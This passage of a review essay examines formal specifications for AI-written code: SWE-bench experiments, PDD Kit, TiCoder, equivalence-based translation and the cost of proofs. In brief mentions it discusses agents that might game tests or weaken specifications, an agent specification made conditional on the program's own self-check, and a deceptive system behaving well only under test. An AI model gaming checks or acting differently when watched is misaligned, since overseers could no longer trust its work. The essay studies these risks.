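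- Each axiom must agree with what the real function does when it runs.
- The formal version of the fix must give the same results as the patched Python code on a large number of generated inputs.
- Language models acting as attackers must fail to find a wrong program that meets the specification.

The attackers were useful even for a one-line fix. When Django deletes an object from the database, it should also clear the object's identifier in memory, but a shortcut for simple deletions did not. An early Nagini specification of the fix accepted two wrong programs. Both used figures that the real code could get only by sending the database an extra query, and a Django test allows only one query. The researchers rewrote the specification so that the program could not use those figures.

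Attackers then wrote twenty more programs. The verifier rejected eighteen, and one used a construct that the tool couldn't translate. The verifier accepted the last one, which cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the deletion failed. The researchers turned this program into a real patch, and it passed the hidden tests, so accepting it was correct.

These checks are much more thorough than most teams could manage, but they don't prove that the Python patch is correct, because the proof covers only a model of the fix. Only tests and audits connect the model to the real code. For Lean and Velvet, the comparison with the real code uses an agent's translation of the model into Python, which Ma and colleagues call the weakest link. They inspected some of the packages by hand but could not inspect them all.

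### What the specifications did for the agent

Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to fix all 500 issues, with different kinds of help:

| What the agent worked from | Passed the hidden tests | Passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| Its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
| Its own English specification | 84.2% | 57.2% |
| A supplied formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |
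| A supplied English specification | 97.8% | 80.0% |

The ranges cover the three formal languages. Except in the first row, the two columns come from separate runs, so values in the second can be slightly higher than in the first.

Ma and colleagues conclude that tests miss many wrong patches, that an agent gains nothing from writing its own specification, and that a correct formal specification helps a great deal. They infer that writing the specification is now the bottleneck. The first conclusion holds up well, but the others need qualifying.

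In the first row, a second model examined each passing patch and wrote new tests for it. A test counted against the patch only if the patch failed it and the project's own fix passed. The audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or about 32%. This lowered the success rate across all 500 issues by 26.8 percentage points, which Ma and colleagues incorrectly describe as 26.8% of the passing patches.

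That is twice the rate in *UTBoost*, perhaps because the auditor wrote its tests with a particular patch in mind. The figure is uncertain because the main results report the outcome of this audit, but an appendix says the researchers had not run it. Still, a rate of around three in ten is plausible, because the same kind of audit overturned 29% or 32% of passing patches (the paper gives both figures) when agents wrote an English specification first.

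The wrong patches look like mistakes rather than cheating. The agents couldn't see the hidden tests, so they couldn't write special cases for them. The researchers also screened every run for attempts to find the answer, and excluded none for cheating. When the agents received Nagini specifications to prove, they didn't weaken the specifications to make the proofs easier. At most 15 of the 7,079 conditions in the 500 specifications went missing in any run.

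So even an agent with benign goals produces many wrong patches that pass the tests, and a stronger check would be useful. But this audit relied on the project's own fix, which isn't available for a new bug. Having agents write and verify their own Nagini specifications didn't help. They fixed no more issues than unaided agents and used about twice as many tokens.

### Whether the gain comes from formality

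The agents that wrote the supplied specifications had seen the project's fix and the hidden tests. The researchers screened the specifications for hints about how to write the fix, but a specification still has to describe what the fixed code should do, which the issue sometimes leaves out.

An issue in the machine-learning library scikit-learn is an extreme case of a specification disclosing the answer. A function returned a list of probability thresholds, and the first could be greater than 1. The person who reported this suggested capping the thresholds at 1, but the maintainers set the first threshold to infinity, and the hidden tests require that value. An agent that follows the issue's suggestion therefore fails, but it could learn the required value by reading the specification. Ma and colleagues recorded unavoidable disclosures like this for 11 to 37 of the 500 issues, depending on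 the language.

Less extreme cases are probably more common. OpenAI's 59.4% amounts to 82 issues with flawed tests or descriptions, and Opus 4.8 failed only 75 issues when working alone. These may not be the same issues, but a specification that fills in missing requirements would help with the flawed ones, so some of the ten-point gain reflects how poorly the issues describe the work.

The results with English specifications are the best evidence that the information in a specification matters more here than its formality. English specifications raised the share of patches passing the hidden tests to 97.8%, slightly higher than any of the formal specifications did, even though the agent had no verifier to check its work against the English.

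Part of the useful information is where to make the change. Agents told only which functions and files to edit fixed 88.2% of the issues in the main results, but between 91.4% and 93.0% in four runs of the same experiment reported in an appendix. The formal specifications added about seven percentage points beyond the location according to the main figure, while the appendix results put the gain from the Nagini specifications at about four points, roughly a third of their total gain. For fixes spread over several files, they raised success by 19.8 points over the agent working alone, but added nothing once the agent knew the location.

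This discrepancy also affects the claim that agents gain nothing from their own specifications. When agents knew the location and wrote their own formal specification, about 91% of their attempts passed the stricter check. That is higher than the 88.2% in the main results, even though those attempts had to pass only the hidden tests. But it isn't higher than the appendix's figures, so it isn't clear whether writing a specification helped these agents.

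Formal specifications scored about 94% on the stricter check and English ones about 80%, but the check was different for each. For English specifications, a model searched for an input on which the patch was wrong. For formal ones, a verifier had to accept the agent's model of the fix, and three language models judged whether it matched the patch. Nobody ran that search on the patches that came with accepted proofs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the comparison therefore doesn't show that English is a weaker way to specify behaviour, although their main text says that only formal specifications close the gap.

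The judges also seem to have been lenient, rejecting only 24 of the 4,987 submissions they saw. When an agent wrote its own specification, the judges were supposed to check that it captured the issue, but a later audit rejected about half of these specifications even when the patch had passed the hidden tests. The table's 84–85% for self-written formal specifications is therefore probably too high. Searching for wrong inputs in both groups of patches would be a fairer test.

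### Five criteria for a good specification

In a separate experiment, the agent had to write only a formal specification and a small program that met it. In each of four runs with Nagini, the agent proved its program correct for at least 499 of the 500 issues.

Three language models then judged each specification by five criteria. The table below illustrates each criterion with the maximum function, and the last column gives the average failure rate over the three formal languages.

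| Criterion | What it requires | A specification that fails | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible | The precondition allows every input that correct code handles | Allows only lists with one element | 3.1% |
| Sound | Correct code meets the specification | Requires the result to be the last element | 13.1% |
| Complete | Faulty code for the specified functions doesn't meet it | Doesn't require the result to be in the list | 3.9% |
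| Sound axioms | The assumptions about unchanged code are true | Assumes a library function sorts downwards when it sorts upwards | 1.9% |
| Faithful | The specification covers all the behaviour the issue requires | Covers only the maximum when the issue also asks for the minimum | 42.5% |

On average, 56% of the specifications met all five criteria, ranging from 46% in Nagini to 61% in Lean. Those that failed usually described some of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest. A verifier can't detect this omission, because a proof that the code meets an incomplete specification is still valid.

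A Django issue shows how this lets a wrong fix through. A web form has separate fields for the year, month and day, and Django passes all three to Python's date function. If the date doesn't exist, Django catches the error and returns the numbers as text. But an enormous year causes a different error, which Django didn't catch, so the page crashed. The agent extended the existing error handling to cover both errors:

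| Year, month and day entered | Old code | Agent's patch | Project's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, 0, 23 | 2017-0-23 | 2017-0-23 | 2017-0-23 |
| 1234567821345678, 1, 1 | crashes | 1234567821345678-1-1 | 0-0-0 |

The agent's specification had only two outcomes, a valid date and a "fallback". The old code violates this specification because it crashes. The agent's patch and the project's fix both satisfy it because it doesn't define the fallback's text. Nagini accepted the agent's proof on the first attempt, but the patch failed the hidden tests, which require "0-0-0".

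The agent could have noticed that an absurd year was a poor result, since it printed that text while checking its work. But the published excerpt of the issue reports only the crash and doesn't mention "0-0-0". Another run produced a specification with the same omission, and all three judges, who had seen the project's fix, rejected it as unfaithful. The agent had not seen the fix, so some of the 42.5% may be behaviour it had little chance of knowing about, which is partly a fault in the issue.

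When agents wrote both a specification and a patch, the specification failed the audit in 92% of the cases where the patch failed the hidden tests, and in 51% of the cases where it passed. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that better specifications go with better patches. That may be true, but this result has the same problem. The hidden tests and the judges both rely on the project's fix, so some link is to be expected. The 51% figure also shows that an agent can often fix a bug correctly with an incomplete specification.

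Success also depends heavily on chance. Over four runs with Nagini, the agent wrote an acceptable specification every time for 24% of the issues, some of the time for 49%, and never for 28%. Four runs would therefore produce at least one acceptable specification for 72% of the issues, but somebody would still have to recognise it, which requires knowing what the people who asked for the software wanted.

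### Larger changes, and changes that leave no trace in the results

The same method works less well on the larger tasks in SWE-bench Pro, where fixes change 146 lines on average, compared with 14 in SWE-bench Verified. Ma and colleagues tried to build packages for its 266 Python tasks, but no formal language worked for 22 of them.

The reason is the same for all 22. These specifications describe the values that a program computes, and the hidden tests for these tasks depend on something else:

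- Sixteen tasks rename code or move it to another file.
- Two change how other code has to call a function.
- Two change an internal data structure without changing its contents.
- Two change effects outside the program's results, such as how it handles other processes.

One task, for instance, renames six commands of the web browser qutebrowser so that they begin with `cmd-`. The commands do the same thing as before, so any specification of their results that accepts the new code also accepts the old code. A simple test that calls a command by its new name would be enough here. About 8% of the tasks were of this kind, so a team that relied only on specifications of results would be unable to check whether some ordinary requests had been carried out.

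On the 242 tasks for which every language worked, the results were quite different from those on the smaller issues:

| What the agent worked from | Passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The task description alone | 61.2% |
| The description and the location of the fix | 61.2% |
| Its own formal specification | 49.2–50.8% |
| A supplied formal specification | 55.8–59.9% |
| A supplied English specification | 73.1% |

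A correct formal specification no longer helped, and writing one lowered the agent's score by about ten points. The English specification still helped a great deal. One likely reason is that the formal specifications cover a smaller share of each fix. The fixes are ten times as large as in SWE-bench Verified, but the Nagini specifications describe slightly fewer functions per task. Ma and colleagues suggest that such a specification leads the agent to focus on the core of the change and less on the rest.

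A complete specification is easier to write in English. For the Django deletion issue, the Velvet specification requires only that the identifier is cleared and the reported count is unchanged. The English one has thirteen criteria, including that the fix must not send another query and must work when the identifier has an unusual name. A formal specification could include these criteria too, but its author would first have to model the database and the naming rules.

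The audit for wrong patches also rejected a much larger share of patches on these tasks. Only 17.4% of the unaided attempts passed both the tests and the audit, so the audit rejected about 72% of the patches that had passed the tests. That figure may overstate how many patches were wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers named tests that check too little as the most common problem in only 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, although they reviewed only tasks that an automated filter had flagged. They also found many tests that were too strict or enforced unstated requirements. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

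All these results come from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models may do better. The later Claude Opus 5 wrote acceptable specifications for most small problems, though real issues are harder to specify because their descriptions omit more of the required behaviour. A stronger model may find more of this missing behaviour by reading the surrounding code, but it would have to ask the maintainers about their arbitrary choices, such as returning "0-0-0".

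## How people check that a specification says what they meant

An agent fixing Django's date form had little chance of guessing that the maintainers wanted "0-0-0", and a verifier couldn't have supplied that information. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Tools can make that judgment easier by asking people about something simpler than a page of logic, such as a plain sentence, an example or a program they already understand.

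### One requirement in PDD Kit

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) presents a prototype, built with Microsoft Research, for teams that can't read every line their agents write. It works inside Chopin, a shared document where a team and its agents plan a change. The project illustrates the process with the requirement "Only admin accounts get admin tokens". A token is a piece of data that a program issues at login and later uses to decide what the user may do. The requirement goes through these steps:

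1. PDD Kit reads the existing code and puts questions to the team on "decision cards". For this requirement, a card might ask what happens to a token when its owner stops being an administrator.
2. It records the answers in plain language in an "intent artifact". It also marks the trusted boundary, beyond which there will be no proof.
3. Two reviewers must approve the result.
4. PDD Kit turns the parts that it can formalize into Verus postconditions.
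5. A coding agent writes the code, and Verus checks a proof that the code meets the postconditions for every input. Tests cover what a proof can't reach, such as a cryptography library from another supplier. A language model also looks for gaps, which go back to the coding agent.
6. The pull request arrives with a receipt. Each result is labelled to show whether it rests on a proof or on tests.

If parts of the specification contradict each other, the team gets a new decision to make.

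The postcondition for this requirement might look like this:

```
fn issue_token(account: &Account) -> (token: Token)
    ensures token.is_admin ==> account.is_admin
```

The arrow means that if the token is an admin token, the account must be an admin account, so an ordinary user can't be given one. A function that never issues admin tokens, and so locks every administrator out, would still satisfy this condition. It would also satisfy the English sentence, read literally. If the team also wants every administrator to get an admin token, the arrow has to point both ways (`<==>`). Anyone on the team could answer "Should every admin account get an admin token?" without knowing Verus.

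Step 4 is the weak point because the reviewers approve sentences while Verus checks formulas, so a mistake in translating between them could get past both. GitHub Next uses the term "vibe verification" for the general danger that models writing their own specifications tend to produce vacuous ones. The model that looks for gaps may catch some translation mistakes, but models are unreliable reviewers of specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study of Verus specifications in which model judges missed a quarter of the failures.

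GitHub Next reports no measured benefit, and its chart of how reviewers would spend their time is labelled "illustrative, not measured". There has been at least one trial, on the login code of a demonstration shop called Pet Store. According to Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), a machine-written summary of Microsoft Research's announcement, the developer reviewed only the intent, and verification revealed bugs that were already in the code. The summary doesn't report how many bugs there were, or whether an ordinary code review would have found them. A more informative trial would plant mistakes in the Verus translation and count how many the team noticed.

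### Asking about the examples that matter

PDD Kit is one instance of what Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls intent formalization: turning what a user informally wants into statements that a tool can check. Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single 2. Another expects [1, 3, 4], with no 2 at all. The second meaning can be written down with increasing strictness:

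| Form | For this request | How a tool uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | Runs the program on this list |
| Executable contract | A Python assertion about the input and result | Checks it on each call |
| Logical contract | A postcondition in Dafny, F* or Verus | Proves it for every list |
| Specialised language | A complete description of the task | Generates correct code from it |

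Lahiri argues that a team should go only as far down this list as its software requires. Writing a few tests for the points where a request is ambiguous takes little effort, and a team can add full specifications where a failure would be serious. Even partial specifications can be useful on real code. In one experiment Lahiri describes, model-written postconditions caught one in eight known bugs in large Java projects.

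TiCoder, a research tool, takes relatively little effort to use. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses which tests to show the user. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and the tool runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. For example, suppose that of ten programs for removing duplicates, six keep one copy of a repeated number and four keep none. A test on [1, 2, 3] would waste the user's time, because all ten programs agree. A test on [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] splits them six to four, so either answer from the user eliminates at least four programs.

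Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers on three short Python tasks. For each task, participants had to find the one correct program among five. One version of the assistant showed all five programs. In a second version, participants first judged whether the expected outputs of two tests were right. In a third, they saw the tests without the outputs and supplied the outputs themselves. The second and third versions removed any program inconsistent with the participant's answers.

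| | No questions | Judge a given output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as were both reductions in mental load, but the other differences in this table were not. Some of the gain arose because people who answered the questions correctly then had only three or four programs to choose from. That would help a participant who was guessing, but not enough to double the success rate. The study is small, though, and its tasks were simple enough for GPT-3.5 to attempt. Most participants were academics, although Lahiri describes them as professional developers.

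One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. All participants who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. That one mistake eliminates every correct program and leaves the user with only wrong ones. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. On another task, however, everyone who saw a wrong output rejected it.

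The researchers also ran TiCoder on two larger sets of problems, using a reference solution instead of a person to answer the questions. Within five questions, the share of problems for which the tool's first choice was correct rose by about 46 percentage points. Unlike the reference solution, a real user would make mistakes, so this gain is closer to an upper limit.

### Using examples to test the specification

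The method that exposed weak postconditions in VeriContest also works before anyone writes the program, using examples that people have confirmed. Lahiri scores the results on soundness, which measures whether the specification accepts the right outputs, and completeness, which is the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

Lahiri applies them to a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It said that every element of the result is in both lists, and that the result contains no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But the first clause works in one direction only, like the postcondition about admin tokens. It doesn't say that every common element must be in the result. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the difference looks like this:

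| Result | Right? | One-way specification | Two-way specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | yes | accepts | accepts |
| [ ] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [2] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | no | rejects | rejects |

On these examples the one-way version is perfectly sound but only 50% complete. A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The automated scoring found this gap, along with several others that human reviewers had missed.

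Lahiri's article contains a similar slip. Its Python contract for removing duplicates requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input, and no other numbers. It doesn't limit how many times each number appears in the result, so for the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] it accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], even though the function has added a second 1.

In Dafny, the verifier itself can test a specification against an example:

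```
var m := Maximum([5, 3, 7]);
assert m == 7;
```

When Dafny analyses a call like this one, it uses only the method's postcondition, not its code. If the postcondition doesn't require the result to be in the list, 8 is also a possible answer, so the assertion fails even if the code is right. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that such assertions, with some help from examples that were supposed to fail, exposed every specification defect in a set of 110 Dafny programs. Those programs came with good tests, but a user without tests has to supply the correct outputs, and TiCoder's questions are one way to collect them.

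### Programs and standards that people already trust

A specification is also easier to judge if it requires the new program to behave like something familiar. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, does this for a bitset, a compact way of storing a set of small numbers. Two 64-bit integers can hold any set of numbers from 0 to 127. Adding 5 to the set switches on one bit, and combining two sets takes one logical operation on each pair of integers. The specification requires each operation to have the same effect as it would on an ordinary mathematical set, so a reader can judge it without following the bit arithmetic. Crichton wrote most of the specification by hand and left most of the proof to AI.

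A slow but obvious program can serve the same purpose as the mathematical set. In *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, Swamy (2026) describes how agents wrote and proved about 50 textbook algorithms in F* and its extension Pulse, languages for verified programming. One was Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. Its specification requires every distance it returns to equal the result of a simple recursive function.

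The reader still has to be sure that the simple function is right. The agents proved two facts about it:

- no route is shorter than the distance it gives
- some route has exactly that length

These are the two clauses of the maximum function, adapted to describe a minimum. Once these facts are proved, a reviewer can skip the recursive function and check only how the specification defines a route and its length.

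Swamy needed about a dozen rounds of comments to get the intended specification. The first version required only that the distance from the starting point to itself be at most zero. A later one required that no returned distance exceed the true shortest distance, which a program could satisfy by returning zero everywhere. In another, the program checked its own answer at the end and reported the result, and the specification guaranteed a property only if the check had passed. Other agents missed how odd this was in several rounds of review, and Swamy had to spot it. Swamy now thinks it might have been better to settle the specifications before letting the agents write any code.

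Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep several servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running such a model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, as the Python interpreter project did with CPython.

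When software implements a published standard, a committee has already decided what the software should do. 3DGen, which Lahiri also describes, uses agents to translate the English text of internet standards into a specialised language for data formats. Generated tests help the agents correct the translation, and a verified tool then turns the result into a parser in C or Rust. The system has produced parsers for 20 network formats, including DNS, which computers use to look up internet addresses. People still have to make sure that the translation is faithful, as with the zlib standard.

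### One rule for 1,276 translations

Theorem, Anthropic's partner on the 123 libraries, has a way to avoid writing a separate specification for each program. In some tasks, such as translating or optimising code, the result should behave like the original. People can review that rule once, and a specification generator then applies it to each program. Theorem tested this in *lf-lean* (February 2026), which translated the 1,276 statements of a textbook on logic and programming from Rocq into Lean.

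For each statement, the generator produces a theorem that requires any valid translation to be equivalent to the original, so nobody writes a specification for the individual statement. An agent writes the Lean version, and a separate tool converts it back into Rocq. The agent then has to prove that the converted version is equivalent to the original.

Theorem had to define "equivalent" carefully. Two data types count as equivalent if each can be converted into the other and back without losing anything. Applied to logical statements, that rule makes all true statements equivalent, so in Theorem's example, the single word "True" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct", provided the compiler really was correct. Theorem therefore also required the parts of the two statements to match. Using one rule for every specification saves a great deal of review, but if nobody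 had noticed this problem, it would have affected all 1,276 of them.

Models completed 97% of the translations without help. Six of the remaining statements were too hard for them, but after people solved those by hand, the models finished the rest. Theorem claims a speedup of more than 350 times, based on comparing the 15 hours people spent on those six statements with an estimated 2.75 person-years to do the whole job manually.

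Both figures in this comparison are open to question. The 15 hours leave out the work of building the generator and its tools, which the first project had to do but a second could reuse. The 2.75 years are an estimate based on the median speed of earlier verification projects, 2,558 lines a year. Theorem says it applied this rate to the 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 years. Applying it to the 6,000 lines of the textbook's statements gives about 2.3 years, close to the 2.5 that Theorem reports for the proofs. The saving was clearly large, but the factor of 350 is not a reliable measure of it, and it reflects how well models write proofs as well as what the generator contributed.

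The method works only when the original program already does what people want. If a payroll program uses the wrong tax rate, a faithful translation of it will too.

### Is a specification easier to read than the code?

If people have to read a specification as carefully as they used to read code, they may only have shifted their effort from reading code to reading specifications. The usual reply is that a specification is shorter than the code and changes less often.

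Swamy's project is the best-known kind of evidence that specifications are shorter than code. It produced more than 100,000 lines, of which people needed to review very roughly 5,000. But most of the other lines are presumably proofs, which nobody would have needed without verification, so it is fairer to compare the specification with the executable code. The 5,000 lines cover 52 algorithms, an average of nearly 100 lines each, and many textbook algorithms take fewer lines than that in an ordinary programming language. Swamy adds that people must also understand each algorithm to judge its specification.

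For small changes to existing software, checking the specification may be as much work as checking the code. The Nagini specifications for the 500 SWE-bench issues averaged about 14 conditions each, and the average fix changed 14 lines.

A specification is shorter relative to the code when complicated code has simple behaviour. The FizzBuzz program had 1,053 lines of assembly, but a child can learn the game's rules in a minute. Crichton's bitset is a less extreme example. A specification is therefore most likely to be shorter than the code when programmers have worked hard to make the code fast. Lahiri also mentions rules that hold for a whole module, such as "this tree is always sorted". One well-chosen rule like this can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions.

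Line for line, specifications seem hard to read. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), researchers tested how well people understood Python postconditions that models had written, and found that programmers judged them poorly and with too much confidence. Overconfidence is a particular problem because people who don't realize they have misunderstood a specification won't know to ask for help. It also makes opinion surveys less useful. Programmers in the user study for *SpecSyn* (2026) rated a tool's specifications about as highly as the reference ones, but people can give a good rating to a specification they have misread.

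A stronger argument is that a specification can stay the same while the code changes. Suppose checking a specification takes three times as long as reviewing the code it describes. The specification still saves time from the fourth version of the code onwards, as long as the required behaviour stays the same. Agents rewrite code often, so they could reach a fourth version quickly. Better tools can also reduce what people have to check. Swamy's team found that the lack of termination checks burdened reviewers, so a colleague added them to Pulse. The agents then proved that nearly all the loops finish, so reviewers no longer had to establish this themselves.

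The objection holds for small features that change often, while the reply holds for stable components with complicated internals. In both cases, asking people to judge examples or answer plain questions seems more promising than asking them to read formulas, but the direct evidence is still little more than one study of 15 people.

### Software with no short specification

Some software has no simple behaviour to describe. Even a concurrent queue, which lets several parts of a program add and remove items at once, requires choices before any proof can begin. Tolmach and Klaus list several, such as whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether memory can run out, and which operations nothing may interrupt. Each choice gives a different specification. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would even mean for a machine-learning pipeline. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues,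 2026), a report on a workshop of computer scientists, adds qualities such as performance, security and numerical accuracy, on which AI-generated code often falls short. It calls for tools that question users about their unstated assumptions.

User interfaces are harder still. GitHub Next leaves it to people to decide what makes software "a delight to use", and PDD Kit doesn't try to prove anything about that. But short rules can describe parts of an interface's behaviour. *FlowCheck* (Wu, 2026) lets people use the app itself to state where information should go. A rule might require text typed into a "new task" box to appear in the task list. The tool translates each rule into an analysis of the code. In four apps written by Claude Code, FlowCheck caught all 30 violations that Wu had planted and raised no false alarms, while the leading models Wu tested found fewer violations. Users still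 have to think of the rules themselves.

Business rules are often short but numerous, full of exceptions and likely to change. A complete specification of a payroll system would repeat most of the tax code, and people would have to revise it whenever the law changed. Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, takes a similar view in *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*. Brooker relied on other checks instead of reading the implementation of a lock client, a component that stops two programs from doing the same work at once. Brooker considers these checks worth the effort for components that a lot of other software depends on, but wouldn't require them for most business logic.

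A payroll team could still specify a few rules that stay true when the law changes, such as that net pay plus deductions equals gross pay. Checking this rule would catch a program that lost money through a rounding error, but not one that used last year's tax rate.

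## Costs and benefits when the agent means well

Whether a payroll team should write such rules depends on how much work the check takes, what it would catch, and why the team wants it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for proofs partly because nobody can be sure what an advanced AI system is trying to do. An agent that works on payroll software, though, is probably just trying to finish the task.

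### What remains of the case for guaranteed safe AI

In the proposal, an AI system's output must pass a check before it can affect the world. The check has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't

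One example is a language model that translates programs from C to Rust. The specification requires the two programs to behave the same way and the Rust program to be free of certain security flaws. The world model only has to cover which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Verified code generation is therefore a modest form of guaranteed safe AI, in which the world model covers little more than a computer.

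Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons why testing isn't enough. A deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. That doesn't apply if the agent has benign goals, but the other reasons do. Tests cover only some inputs, and conditions change after release. People will also attack the finished software, and they may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. An attacker can exploit an accidental flaw in a file parser as easily as a deliberate one.

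Cost is another reason to check code against a formal specification. A company has to repeat a thorough evaluation for each new system, but once it has a good specification and efficient proof methods, it can check the next system more cheaply. The same applies to each new version of a program that agents keep rewriting. If the agents mean well, though, the check is worth its cost only if it catches enough mistakes and shortcuts.

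### Why proofs used to cost too much

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that formal verification has been rare because, for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs was lower than the cost of the proofs that would have removed them. Experts spent 20 person-years proving the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C, or about half a working day per line. At that rate, proving a seven-line fix, the median size in SWE-bench Verified, would take three and a half working days.

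Kleppmann expects AI to change this comparison in two ways. Models can write proofs cheaply, and it doesn't matter if some attempts are nonsense, because the checker rejects them and the model tries again. AI also produces a great deal of code, which Kleppmann would rather see proved correct than reviewed by humans. The hard part then becomes writing the specification, which Kleppmann considers far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

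Leonardo de Moura goes further in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, arguing that verification will stop being a cost once AI can write verified software as easily as unverified software. Certifying software for aircraft and medical devices now takes years, and de Moura thinks proofs could reduce that to weeks. De Moura has an interest in this outcome as the creator of Lean, chief architect of the organisation that develops it, and a vice president at Amazon Web Services (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*).

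Cryptography shows signs of the change. Slides from Lean (2026) quote Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." But cryptography is a favourable case, because its algorithms have exact public descriptions that rarely change, and failures are expensive. De Moura's example is Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL library. Reviewers missed it for two years, and companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars dealing with it.

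The people who could prevent such a bug are often not the ones it harms. Kleppmann points out that users bear much of the cost of bugs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes the same problem in open-source software, where everyone who uses a library would benefit from a proof but the maintainers would have to do the work. Easier proofs reduce this problem but don't remove it. A proof also brings no benefit if nobody runs the verified code. miTLS, a verified library for secure connections, took ten years to develop but has few users, partly because applications written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to use it.

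The same essay estimates that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the program's length. By that rule, a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years at seL4's rate, or 200 if AI made the work ten times faster. The essay gave three to ten times as the most plausible speedup over the next few years. Anthropic and Theorem's crash-freedom proofs took only a few weeks, which suggests that this forecast was too cautious, though they establish much less about each program than seL4's proof does.

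### Proofs about models and the physical world

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that a proof is about a system of symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software. The tool could rule out certain bugs in the code, but not a faulty transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. If proofs had prevented every software failure, the failure rate would have fallen from about 50% to 40%.

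Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that they don't need a perfect model. Martinez Suñe notes that a safety specification can allow for a small probability of harm. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model only has to err on the safe side. For example, it might set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value. A monitor can then compare the model with what happens and switch to a safer backup system if the two don't match.

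Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this approach only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too strong, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is.

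This dispute matters less for ordinary code, because Dickson, Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds all favour verifying software, and a processor is much easier to model than a human body. The objection matters more when a program depends on people, sensors or other companies' services.

One of Dickson's points does apply to ordinary software. The recipient of a proof has to know that it describes the system they are using. The kernel that checked packet filters in 1996 had the filter's code and derived from it the formula the proof had to establish. Someone using an online payroll service doesn't have the code, so a valid proof might be about a different program from the one that calculates their pay.

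### Two attempts to formalize a paper

Several people have published accounts of using agents for formal verification, with rough figures for the effort. One of the earliest is *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods. In 2025 its author used an early version of Claude Code to turn an old research paper about concurrent programs into Lean. About halfway through, the project had 2,535 lines of Lean, nearly all written by the agent. The author thinks the work probably took longer than it would have by hand.

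The most serious errors were rare misunderstandings of a concept. The agent wrote these misunderstandings into the comments and later relied on them. Lean reported no error, because a definition can be consistent and still not mean what its author intended. Galois says that more than 60% of the code was definitions, although its line counts suggest closer to half. Either way, an auditor would have to read well over a thousand lines.

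A later trial went better. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how the company Succinct checked its paper on VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to a kind of cryptographic proof. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The paper contained about thirty pages of new arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 helped state its main theorems in Lean and wrote the proofs largely on their own.

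People spent one to two times as long checking the paper's arguments as writing the paper. Dalal says that even experts often need ten times as long. They found one real error. The paper had claimed that a protocol was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing, but the protocol met only a slightly weaker standard, which allows a negligible leak. The error made no practical difference, so the main benefit was greater confidence in the other arguments.

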